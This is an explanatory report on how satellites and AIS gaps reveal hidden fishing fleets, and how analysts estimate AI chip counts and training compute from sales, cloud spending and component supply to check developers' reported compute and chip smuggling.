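Satellites could not show which of these applied. Park said in Eco-Business' *Are Chinese ‘dark fleets’ illegally defying sanctions* that South Korean officials had inspected vessels with papers apparently from North Korean authorities. That suggests a breach of sanctions, and CSIS states that North Korea sells squid permits to Chinese companies. In March 2021 the United Nations (2021) panel of experts on North Korea urged governments to watch for vessels that obtained such permits and hid their identities. But the documents came from only some of the vessels,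 so "likely" was the right word for the fleet as a whole.

Hanich and Seto apply the argument to fishing after September 2017, but the squid season normally starts in May, so some of the 2017 catch came before the ban. Global Fishing Watch later valued the squid caught in breach of the ban through 2020 at $700 million. Its estimates for the four full seasons add up to about $856 million, and squid caught before the ban may explain the difference.

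Before the study appeared, other governments had told the UN panel that about 200 Chinese vessels were fishing in North Korean waters. China replied that it had prohibited fishing there and that some of the ships had stayed in Chinese coastal waters. It called other allegations "baseless" and asked for more evidence. When Urbina asked for comment on the satellite findings, China's foreign ministry said that the country had conscientiously enforced the sanctions and punished illegal fishing, but it neither admitted nor denied that the vessels had been there.

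### The decline in 2020

Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis* repeated the method for the 2020 season. It found about 700 vessels, close to the number in 2018, but during the peak months of September to November there were about 50% fewer than in previous years. It estimated the catch at about 53,000 tonnes, worth $170 million.

Global Fishing Watch suggested two causes for the decline, the pandemic and closer satellite monitoring. Evidence from North Korea's west coast favours the pandemic. Paolo and colleagues found even more dark fishing west of the Korean Peninsula than in the squid grounds to the east. From 2017 to 2019 the western area had the highest density of fishing vessels in the world, at about 40 per 1,000 square kilometres. Numbers peaked each May, when China closes its waters to fishing, and fell by 85% when North Korea shut its borders during the pandemic. The squid study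 had publicised the eastern fleet, so publicity about satellite monitoring is a weak explanation for such a large drop in the west.

The decline continued in 2021. SeafoodSource reported that a draft by the UN panel counted 428 foreign vessels in North Korean waters from April to June, down from more than 1,500 in the same months of earlier years. These counts are not comparable with the 904 vessels of 2017, because they appear to cover waters next to China's own zone rather than the squid grounds.

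### How much of the world's fishing is dark

Paolo and colleagues detected an average of about 63,300 vessels at any moment in the coastal waters they examined, of which 42–49% were fishing vessels. They concluded that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21–30% of transport and energy vessels.

Including dark vessels changes the map of world fishing. AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia have similar amounts of fishing, but 70% of the fishing vessels detected by radar were in Asia, with nearly 30% of the total in China's exclusive economic zone. AIS data also suggest far more fishing on the European side of the Mediterranean than on the African side, but radar detected roughly similar numbers of fishing vessels on both.

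False detections are unlikely to explain these results. To estimate how common they were, the researchers looked at remote waters where they expected few dark vessels. Even if every unmatched detection there was false, the error rate would be only about 2%. Missed vessels are a larger problem. Radar detected more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. The rate dropped steeply below 25 metres, and many industrial fishing vessels are only 10 to 20 metres long.

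The classification of vessels is less certain. About 30,000 untracked vessels were present at any time, and 63% to 77% of them (18,900 to 23,100) were fishing vessels, depending on the mix of ships the researchers assumed when they calibrated the model. The untracked share of the fishing fleet varies much less, from 72% to 76%, because relabelling a vessel changes both the number of untracked fishing vessels and the size of the fleet.

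Dark vessels can report their catches to their governments, and many are small, so the 72–76% is not the share of fish that goes unreported. The images also covered only about 15% of the ocean, mostly near the coast. Farther out, where vessels tend to be larger, 60–90% of fishing vessels use AIS. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* searched for dark longliners in the open ocean and found no large hidden fleet near French Polynesia or Kiribati.

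*Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*, a 2026 review, also cautions that a missing signal does not necessarily mean illegal fishing, though it says the radar results may point to more of it than earlier estimates did. The longline study reports that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on an international blacklist broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021. Among about 200 vessels with reported cases of forced labour, around a quarter did. Paolo and colleagues found about the same share for fishing vessels in general, so a missing signal alone would have been little help in finding the vessels with forced labour cases.

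### When a vessel stops broadcasting

A vessel that normally broadcasts but goes silent may be more suspicious than one that never had a transponder. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) looked for these silences in 3.7 billion AIS messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019.

Most of the work was ruling out signal gaps with innocent causes. The researchers excluded waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where crowded traffic interferes with signals, and areas where satellites received ten or fewer positions a day from each vessel. They also excluded gaps shorter than 12 hours. They kept the remaining gaps only if satellites had received at least 14 positions in the 12 hours before the gap, which suggests that reception was good and the transponder was working.

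This left 55,368 suspected cases of deliberate disabling. These gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the fishing fleet's time at sea, depending on whether the researchers counted only the first two weeks of each gap or all of it. In a test against known cases, 86% of the gaps the method flagged were deliberate. If the same rate holds for the full dataset, about 7,750 of the suspected cases were false alarms. The strict filters also made the method miss many cases of deliberate disabling.

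| Flag | Suspected cases | Share of time at sea hidden |
|---|---|---|
| China | 15,624 | 3.0–5.4% |
| Taiwan | 12,867 | 3.8–6.3% |
| Spain | 4,100 | 6.5–13.8% |
| United States | 3,543 | 4.7–8.3% |
| All vessels | 55,368 | 3.2–6.0% |

Spanish and American vessels hid a larger share of their time than Chinese ones, but this does not make them worse offenders. Hidden time is measured from gaps in AIS broadcasts, so a fleet that never broadcasts would have none, and AIS transponders are more common on vessels from richer countries.

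Crews also have lawful reasons to turn off their transponders. Those on tuna purse seiners often did so in areas with frequent pirate attacks, off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea. Near Alaska, crews of American trawlers probably did so to hide good fishing grounds from competitors, though American authorities could still track them through VMS. In another case, a crew turned off its vessel's transponder but left one running on the fishing gear, which revealed a meeting with a refrigerated cargo ship. The fishing vessel's flag state confirmed that the two ships had transferred fish, and both had permission to do so.

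Gaps in tracking data can also have technical causes. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributed most of the hidden fishing activity in its area to problems such as poor satellite coverage, and only 11–16% to deliberate disabling of tracking devices.

Investigators can narrow the list of suspect ships by checking whether each one was large enough to be required to use AIS. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate a ship's type and tonnage from radar images, partly with data on 8,096 vessels. If a ship's estimated tonnage is well above the legal limit and no AIS signal matches it, the missing signal needs an explanation. Tonnage is hard to estimate from radar images because it measures internal volume, which a view from above shows only indirectly.

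A fall in AIS signals can also be mistaken for a fall in activity. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) compared radar and AIS records of cargo shipping at Russian ports. At the western ports, activity in the AIS record fell by about half, while the radar measure stayed slightly above its earlier level. At the eastern ports, the two records moved together. The study describes this pattern as consistent with ships in the west turning off their transponders, but does not estimate how much cargo those ships carried.

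### Squid vessels off Argentina

The high seas next to Argentina's exclusive economic zone accounted for 16% of all the hours that Welch and colleagues attributed to disabled transponders, more than any other area. Squid jiggers, vessels that fish with bright lamps and rows of hooked lures, do much of the fishing there. They come from distant ports and often stay at sea by transferring their catch to refrigerated cargo ships.

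Squid jiggers worldwide had 16,021 suspected cases of switching off their tracking signals, which hid 5.0–7.2% of their time at sea. In more than half of these cases, a cargo ship was loitering close enough for the two vessels to have met. Many gaps also began near the boundary of Argentina's exclusive economic zone. That area had over 47% of all suspected cases next to exclusive economic zones, more than the amount of fishing there would predict.

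Both patterns are consistent with crews entering Argentine waters to fish illegally and then transferring the squid to a cargo ship without visiting a port. But the best squid grounds may lie along the boundary, and lawful transfers happen in the same places. The gaps can therefore help patrols decide where to look, but they don't prove that a vessel fished illegally.

Argentina's coast guard caught at least two vessels that had turned off their AIS. The *Oyang 77* had done so nine times near the boundary before the coast guard escorted it to port, where it faced charges of fishing illegally in Argentine waters. The Chinese vessel *Lu Rong Yuan Yu 668* had gone silent twice on the high seas outside the zone. Welch and colleagues do not say that the coast guard used the gaps to find either vessel. The cases show that some silent vessels were fishing illegally, but two arrests are too few to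 estimate how many.

The size of the fleets behind these signals is uncertain. The Republican majority staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) put China's distant-water fleet at between 2,000 and 16,000 vessels. The higher figures include foreign-flagged vessels and those linked to China's maritime militia. Any catch estimate based on the number of vessels would also vary eightfold. The report attributes 44% of the world's fishing effort from 2022 to 2024 to this fleet.

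### Comparing tracks with reported catches

A few studies have used tracking data to look for catches missing from official reports. Welch and colleagues cite one on Chinese vessels in the Northwest Pacific. It found that more than half of the vessels had suspected AIS gaps and estimated that more than half of their chub mackerel catch was unreported.

The study of the northeast Pacific made a less direct comparison. It mapped where blue and mako sharks overlapped with tuna vessels that had disabled their AIS between 2017 and 2021, then compared this overlap with the shark catches that vessels had reported to the region's tuna commission. In most places, more overlap went with larger reported catches. Seven areas had a lot of overlap but low reported catches, and the researchers used the usual relation between overlap and reported catches to estimate how much catch might be missing from the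 reports.

These seven areas are good places to send observers, but the estimate assumes that vessels near sharks catch as many as vessels elsewhere do. Crews who fish at a different depth, or with hooks that sharks can bite through, could catch far fewer and report them honestly. Satellite data cannot distinguish those crews from ones who caught sharks and left them out of the logbook.

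## Estimating AI compute from chip sales and cloud revenue

Researchers can count fishing vessels by satellite, but they have to assume how much each one catches in a day. Similarly, analysts can use sales and rental records to work out roughly how many AI chips exist and who pays for them, but these records do not show what a developer did with its chips.

### Chips, operations and utilisation

To train an AI model, a developer feeds it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. *Inference* means running the model afterwards, for example to answer users' questions. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, the unit of training compute. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second (FLOP/s).

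An *AI chip* is a processor that does a very large number of these operations at once. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of the world's AI compute, describes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples in *What you need to know about AI chips*. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them to *H100-equivalents*. The H100, a Hopper chip, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

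These are speeds on paper. *Utilisation* is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves on a real task, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For one training run:

**training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × running time**

Meta published enough about Llama 3 405B for outsiders to check the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it reported for training. Meta used 16,000 H100s, each with a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 69 days to reach that total. Training also needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of data. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders still rely on Meta for the inputs to these calculations. Developers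 of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, generally publish neither the total nor the numbers needed to calculate it.

### What developers have to report

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act has the most direct reporting duty. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training. The developer must also record the amount in technical documents that the Commission's AI Office can request. Guidelines from 2025 let the developer estimate the amount from its chips and their running time, or from the size of the model and its training data, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, but the Act does not require them to publish the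 amount.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework. Neither document has to state the training compute. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. A 2023 federal executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

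Under all of these rules, the developer calculates its own compute, much as a longliner's crew fills in its own logbook. A developer that wants to avoid oversight has a reason to arrive at a number just below the threshold, and an authority that doubts the number needs a second record to check it against.

### Chip units from revenue and prices

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power. It does not regularly publish the number of chips it sells, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI converts the revenue into chips in three steps:

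1. It starts with Nvidia's revenue from AI computing, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. This excludes networking equipment. Another 1–4% comes off for software and other items that are not hardware.
2. It divides the rest among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, they put Blackwell at "nearly 70%" of computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025.
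3. It divides each type's revenue by an average price from press reports and analysts.

The price per chip is the least reliable input, because large customers negotiate discounts and some buy complete servers. In the model, about $126 billion of revenue comes from Hopper chips sold outside China. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given unit totals that outsiders can compare with the model. The last row of the table counts each Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100-equivalents.

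| Sold outside China through October 2025 | Nvidia's figure (million) | Epoch AI's model (million) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.0 | 4.3 | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 3.0 | 2.54 | −15% |
| **All chips** | **7.0** | **6.84** | **−2%** |
| All chips in H100-equivalents | 11.6 | 10.7 | −7% |

The totals agree better than the parts because the two errors are in opposite directions. The Hopper figures match partly because Epoch AI had Huang's figure in mind when it set its price ranges for 2024 and 2025. The Blackwell row is a fairer test, and an error of 15% is good for an estimate that starts from revenue.

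Other chips need different methods. Google designs its TPUs and buys them through Broadcom, so analysts combine Broadcom's statements about its revenue with an estimate of what a TPU costs to make. Amazon has disclosed some volumes for Trainium, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* identifies the Trainium estimates as the least certain. Most of the 90% ranges in *AI Chip Sales* stay within a factor of about 1.5 of the median in either direction.

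Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. About 16 million were operating, assuming that chips take three months to install. The number of physical chips shipped was also roughly 20 million, since slower chips balanced faster ones, but the two counts will diverge as newer chips replace older ones.

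These totals are already out of date. Epoch AI found that the capacity chip companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is a tenth of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025.

### Who owns the chips

To divide Nvidia's sales among its customers, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements. In most quarters of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts estimated each company's share in 2024, putting Microsoft at roughly 21% and Meta at 11%.

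The researchers then compared these shares with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment while it was building more AI data centres, so the researchers raised its share to about 13%. The change makes sense, but capital spending can no longer serve as an independent check on Meta's figure because it was used to set it.

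Meta is one of the few buyers to have announced how many chips it planned to buy. In January 2024 it gave a figure of 340,000 Hopper chips for that year. Omdia, a market research firm, later estimated that it had bought 224,000, about a third fewer. Meta never confirmed whether it had met its plan, so it is unclear whether the estimate was too low or Meta bought fewer chips than planned.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google had the most, with around 5 million H100-equivalents. Its TPUs made up almost 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips.

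Epoch AI used customs records in October 2026 to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The figures for China can differ because customs records place chips by country and the ownership estimates place them by company.

### The Guardian's count of Microsoft's chips

In August 2026 the Guardian used internal Microsoft documents to report that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips installed in mid-2026, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*. Microsoft said the newspaper's estimates were inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions.

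A rough check against the sales data makes the count of 2.2 million plausible. Nvidia had sold 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, and Microsoft's 21% share of revenue would correspond to about 1.5 million of them. The other 700,000 would have to come from deliveries over the following months, older Nvidia chips and other makers. This check is too crude to settle the dispute, because Microsoft's share of revenue may differ from its share of chips, and a true count of 1.8 million would fit the sales data about as well.

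The Guardian's count of 2.2 million chips is also not enough to determine their computing power, which would be 2.2 million H100-equivalents if all were H100s and about 5.6 million if all were Blackwells. Analysts can estimate the computing power of individual sites without the owner's figures. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* uses satellite and drone images of the buildings and cooling equipment, along with company disclosures, to estimate that one site in Georgia has 769,000 H100-equivalents. That would be about 300,000 Blackwell chips, or a seventh of the Guardian's total.

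### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share chips with the rest of their parent companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, which include both training and inference:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
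|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an assumed share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Estimates of its data centres |

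Together the medians come to about 6.1 million, less than two-fifths of the 16 million that were operating.

OpenAI has disclosed that its computers used 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. To convert that into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI bought each year resembled the mix Nvidia sold. An H100 in a server draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of other equipment. A Blackwell chip draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much work. With H100s alone, 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and with Blackwells alone it would support 2.3 million. The assumed mix gives an estimate of 1.74 million. There is a small chance that OpenAI's figure includes cooling and other building overheads, in which case it had fewer chips.

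For Google DeepMind, the hard part is dividing up Google's fleet. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of its machine-learning compute served the cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind used 35% of that half, mainly to run its models for business customers, and 57% of the other half:

**(50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%**

Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, so DeepMind's share comes to 1.6 million. Neither the 35% nor the 57% comes from Google's accounts, which is why DeepMind's range is much wider than SpaceXAI's.

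Estimates of a developer's compute also depend on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI may not control. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter.

### Checking the chips against their parts

All these estimates depend on the total number of chips, which analysts can check against the supply of parts. A leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which stores data close to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that three companies make the memory and one, TSMC of Taiwan, does the packaging. To estimate how much memory a given number of chips needed, Epoch AI calculates:

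**memory spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield**

The yield, meaning the share of packages that work, matters because a faulty package wastes the memory inside it. The researchers also count two-thirds of the memory in the quarter before each chip's sale, and add chips that companies had made but not yet sold.

In 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the $35 billion memory supply and 87% of TSMC's packaging capacity. If they had made 20% more chips than estimated, they would have needed 108% of the memory supply and 104% of the packaging capacity, so the estimates are unlikely to be much too low. They could more easily be too high, because memory and packaging that the four companies did not use would be attributed to other buyers.

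The supply figures also contain errors. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the researchers drew straight lines between analysts' year-end estimates. Figures for single quarters can easily be wrong. For example, the four companies appear to have used 99% of the packaging in the first quarter of 2025.

Some residuals have a known explanation. In the last quarter of 2024, the four companies left 36% of the memory supply unaccounted for, worth about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December. According to one analyst firm, Samsung sent them about 7 million units that month, worth perhaps $1.3 to $1.7 billion, or at least half of the residual. The unaccounted share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

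Another check supports the same cost data. When the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that by the estimated cost of making an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports.

### From cloud bills to chip-hours

Cloud companies charge for AI chips by the hour, so a developer's bill gives a second estimate of its fleet:

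**chip-hours = spending ÷ price per chip-hour**

**number of chips = yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)**

Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because its spending was rising quickly, Epoch AI estimated that its annualized spending had reached $3.58 billion by the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour, that would pay for about 209,000 H100-equivalents running all year, with a range of 145,000 to 298,000. Using the 2024 total instead would give 146,000, which is closer to the average number rented during the year than the number at year-end.

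The estimate depends just as much on the hourly price. The market rate for an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, and large customers with long contracts pay less. The same spending would rent about 272,000 chips at $1.50 an hour, or 163,000 at $2.50.

For OpenAI, Epoch AI could compare the cloud bill with the power figures:

| End of year | H100-equivalents from power | H100-equivalents from cloud spending |
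|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The 2025 estimates differ by only 6%. The 2024 estimates differ by about a third, but their ranges overlap. This agreement is better evidence for the method than for OpenAI's honesty. OpenAI disclosed the power figures, and the spending figures describe its own accounts, so the estimates would still agree if a company understated both by the same proportion.

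Anthropic's figures are less consistent. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported spending that year was 42% of OpenAI's. The gap may be partly because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, and partly because it rents many of Amazon's and Google's chips, which cost less than Nvidia's. OpenAI may also have overestimated its competitor's capacity. A separate estimate based on two of Amazon's data-centre sites suggests that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents in Trainium chips alone, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is reasonable.

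### What company filings add

A supplier's financial filings are more independent, because the supplier must report its revenue whatever a customer says about training. Outside auditors check the annual reports of listed companies in the United States, and executives risk penalties for false statements. But filings seldom name customers or give the number of chips those customers used.

In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia stated that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting chips from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. The statement confirms that OpenAI is a major user, but Nvidia did not give an amount that could be checked against reported compute.

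The cloud company CoreWeave discloses more. In the first quarter of 2026, it had about $2 billion in revenue, with 45% coming from one customer and 20% from another. Epoch AI concludes that these were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively. If so, OpenAI paid CoreWeave about $400 million, enough to rent roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents for the quarter at an illustrative price of $1.50 an hour each. Quarterly reports don't go through a full audit, and the $400 million may include storage and other services. If Microsoft passed some of its CoreWeave capacity on to OpenAI, adding up the two companies' chips would count that capacity twice.

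The same report gives an upper bound on the spending of a third customer, Meta. Meta had signed a contract with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. But no customer besides the top two made up more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue, so Meta was paying at most $800 million a year in early 2026. An analyst who assumed that all the chips under contract were already running would have overestimated the capacity Meta rented from CoreWeave by a factor of nearly three.

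### A worked reconciliation

The following example is illustrative and describes no real company. A developer declares one training run on 100,000 chips. Each has a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. They ran at 35% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

**100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

Suppose cloud bills show that the developer rented these chips for the whole year. At the same utilisation, the chips could have done 11.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The raw residual, which is the amount beyond what the developer declared, is 8.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for three more runs of the same size.

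Not all of that is hidden training, because developers also use chips for inference and experiments, and some chips sit idle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between inference and R&D in 2025. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D, and most of that was used for research and experiments, not final training runs. Other developers show a similar pattern.

The table divides the hypothetical fleet's compute under different assumptions. The first column gives the assumed idle time, and the second gives the share of the remaining time that goes to inference. The last two columns show what is left after subtracting the declared run and experiments, if experiments take 30% or 60% of research and development. Amounts are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

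| Idle time | Inference share of working time | Research and development | Residual if experiments take 30% | Residual if experiments take 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.0 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| 10% | 30% | 7.0 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| 30% | 50% | 3.9 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

In the second row, with few experiments, the residual is large enough to include most of a second, undeclared run. With more experiments, the residual almost disappears, even though the developer's chips and declared run are the same. A negative residual means the assumed shares are wrong, because the developer cannot have used more compute than it had.

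Epoch's finding about 2024 makes the right-hand column more realistic for a company like OpenAI. An analyst using that column would miss a second run that the developer had called an experiment. Detecting it would require separate evidence of how much of the fleet served users or ran small experiments, which neither chip sales nor cloud bills provide.

The number of chips is uncertain too. The range for OpenAI's fleet extends about 25% on either side of the median. An error of that size in the example would change the yearly capacity by 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the whole declared run. The precision of the arithmetic can matter even more, because chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could therefore do up to twice as many operations with the same fleet.

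Supplier records are much better for checking the size of a fleet. If a developer claimed to have 100,000 chips but its cloud bills implied 200,000, the usual errors in price and timing would be too small to explain the difference. A false claim about one training run is harder to catch, especially at a large company. The run in the example would use only about 1.4% of the computing that OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could do in a year. If the whole fleet could work on a single model at the same speed and utilisation, it would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two days.

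## How far the fishing cases carry over to AI compute

Estimates of AI compute and the market formula for southern bluefin tuna catches both start from sales records. Most of the uncertainty in both comes from the assumptions analysts have to add to those records.

Researchers who study hidden AI compute have compared it with fields other than fishing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) refers to nuclear arms control, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on tax evasion and corporate fraud to guess how much chip smuggling goes undetected. The fishing comparisons below do not come from these papers.

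### The market formula's inputs, applied to compute

| Input for tuna | Counterpart for compute | Evidence compared with tuna |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales that the observed markets handle | Share of AI chips that the observed makers sell | Better |
| Fish sold more than once | Resold chips, or capacity that one company rents and then rents out again | Better for owners, little better for renters |
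| Farmed and imported fish | Other customers' use of the same chips | Worse |
| Sales outside the wholesale markets | Smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad | Better for the world total, no better for China |
| Gutted weight to whole weight | Number of chips to number of operations | Much worse |
| Delay from catch to sale | Delay from shipment to use | Worse |

AI compute's clearest advantage over fishing is in the share of the trade that analysts can observe. Nobody could check the panel's figure for Tokyo and Yaizu against a physical limit. The supply of memory and packaging, however, limits how many chips the known makers could have sold without analysts noticing.

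Double counting can inflate estimates of both fishing catches and AI compute. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its chip ownership data, which had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "other" owners. The error had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, and correcting it brought the total into line with chip sales. Tuna could be counted twice when sellers bought it back and auctioned it again, but analysts had no comparable total to check against.

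One user's share is harder to separate from the total for AI compute than for fish. Japan's surveyors could read a tag at auction to see which country had caught a fish, but sales records don't show whether a chip in a Google data centre is training a model, ranking search results or serving a cloud customer. Converting chips to operations is also much less certain because it depends on running time, utilisation and the precision of the arithmetic, whereas Japan's factor of 1.15 for converting gutted tuna to whole weight barely changes from year to year.

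Japan had nearly 30,000 tags as evidence of the delay before use, while chip analysts mostly assume a delay of about three months. Chipmakers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. If the installed total grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-month error in the delay changes the estimate of that total by about a quarter.

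### What makes chips different from fish

Chips can be used for years, unlike fish, so one bought in 2024 can still be training models in 2027. A developer's capacity this year therefore depends on all the chips it has bought and not yet retired, and a chip missing from the records adds unreported compute every year it runs. Ten thousand unrecorded H100s at 40% utilisation could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, enough to pass California's threshold. But an inspector can recount chips later, which is impossible with fish that people have eaten.

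Concealment also tends to start later with chips than with fish. A crew can leave a fish out of the logbook before anyone on shore has weighed it, but Nvidia has normally recorded a chip's sale before someone smuggles it. The world total therefore already includes the chip, and only its recorded owner and location are wrong. Adding an estimate of smuggled chips to total sales would count them twice.

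Regulators can count chips at the factory more easily than CCSBT can count fish on dozens of vessels in the Southern Ocean, because the supply of leading chips is most concentrated at its source. A few companies design the chips, and TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging. The tuna trade is more concentrated when it reaches importers. According to Clarke, two trading companies handled nearly half of Japan's southern bluefin imports in 2021, and 36 others handled the rest.

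A count of chips at the factory cannot show how a developer later divides them between training and inference. The fishing effort that Japanese longliners reported in Area 2 posed a similar problem, because the same number of hooks could have caught bigeye or southern bluefin tuna.

Knowing the total is also less useful for AI rules than it was for tuna. The effect on a fish stock depends largely on the total catch, so CCSBT could use a market estimate even without knowing which vessels had underreported. Training thresholds, however, apply to individual models. A developer that uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds California's threshold if it trains one model, but not if it trains twenty separate models with 10²⁵ FLOP each.

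### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world total but roughly a third of China's.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated each side separately. To estimate how many chips left the supply chain, it added up allegations from indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in all, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Before any discount for false allegations, the total would be about 350,000 if these sources covered 80% of the smuggling and 2.8 million if they covered 10%. As with the market formula, most of the uncertainty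 comes from dividing by a poorly known share.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. It assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Satellite estimates of squid catches have the same structure.

The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are close. But the top of each range is about ten times the bottom, and both estimates use some of the same cases, so their agreement is modest evidence. Other published estimates add less support than they seem to because they are not independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but started from the CNAS figure. Epoch AI also based much of its dealer model on the CNAS work.

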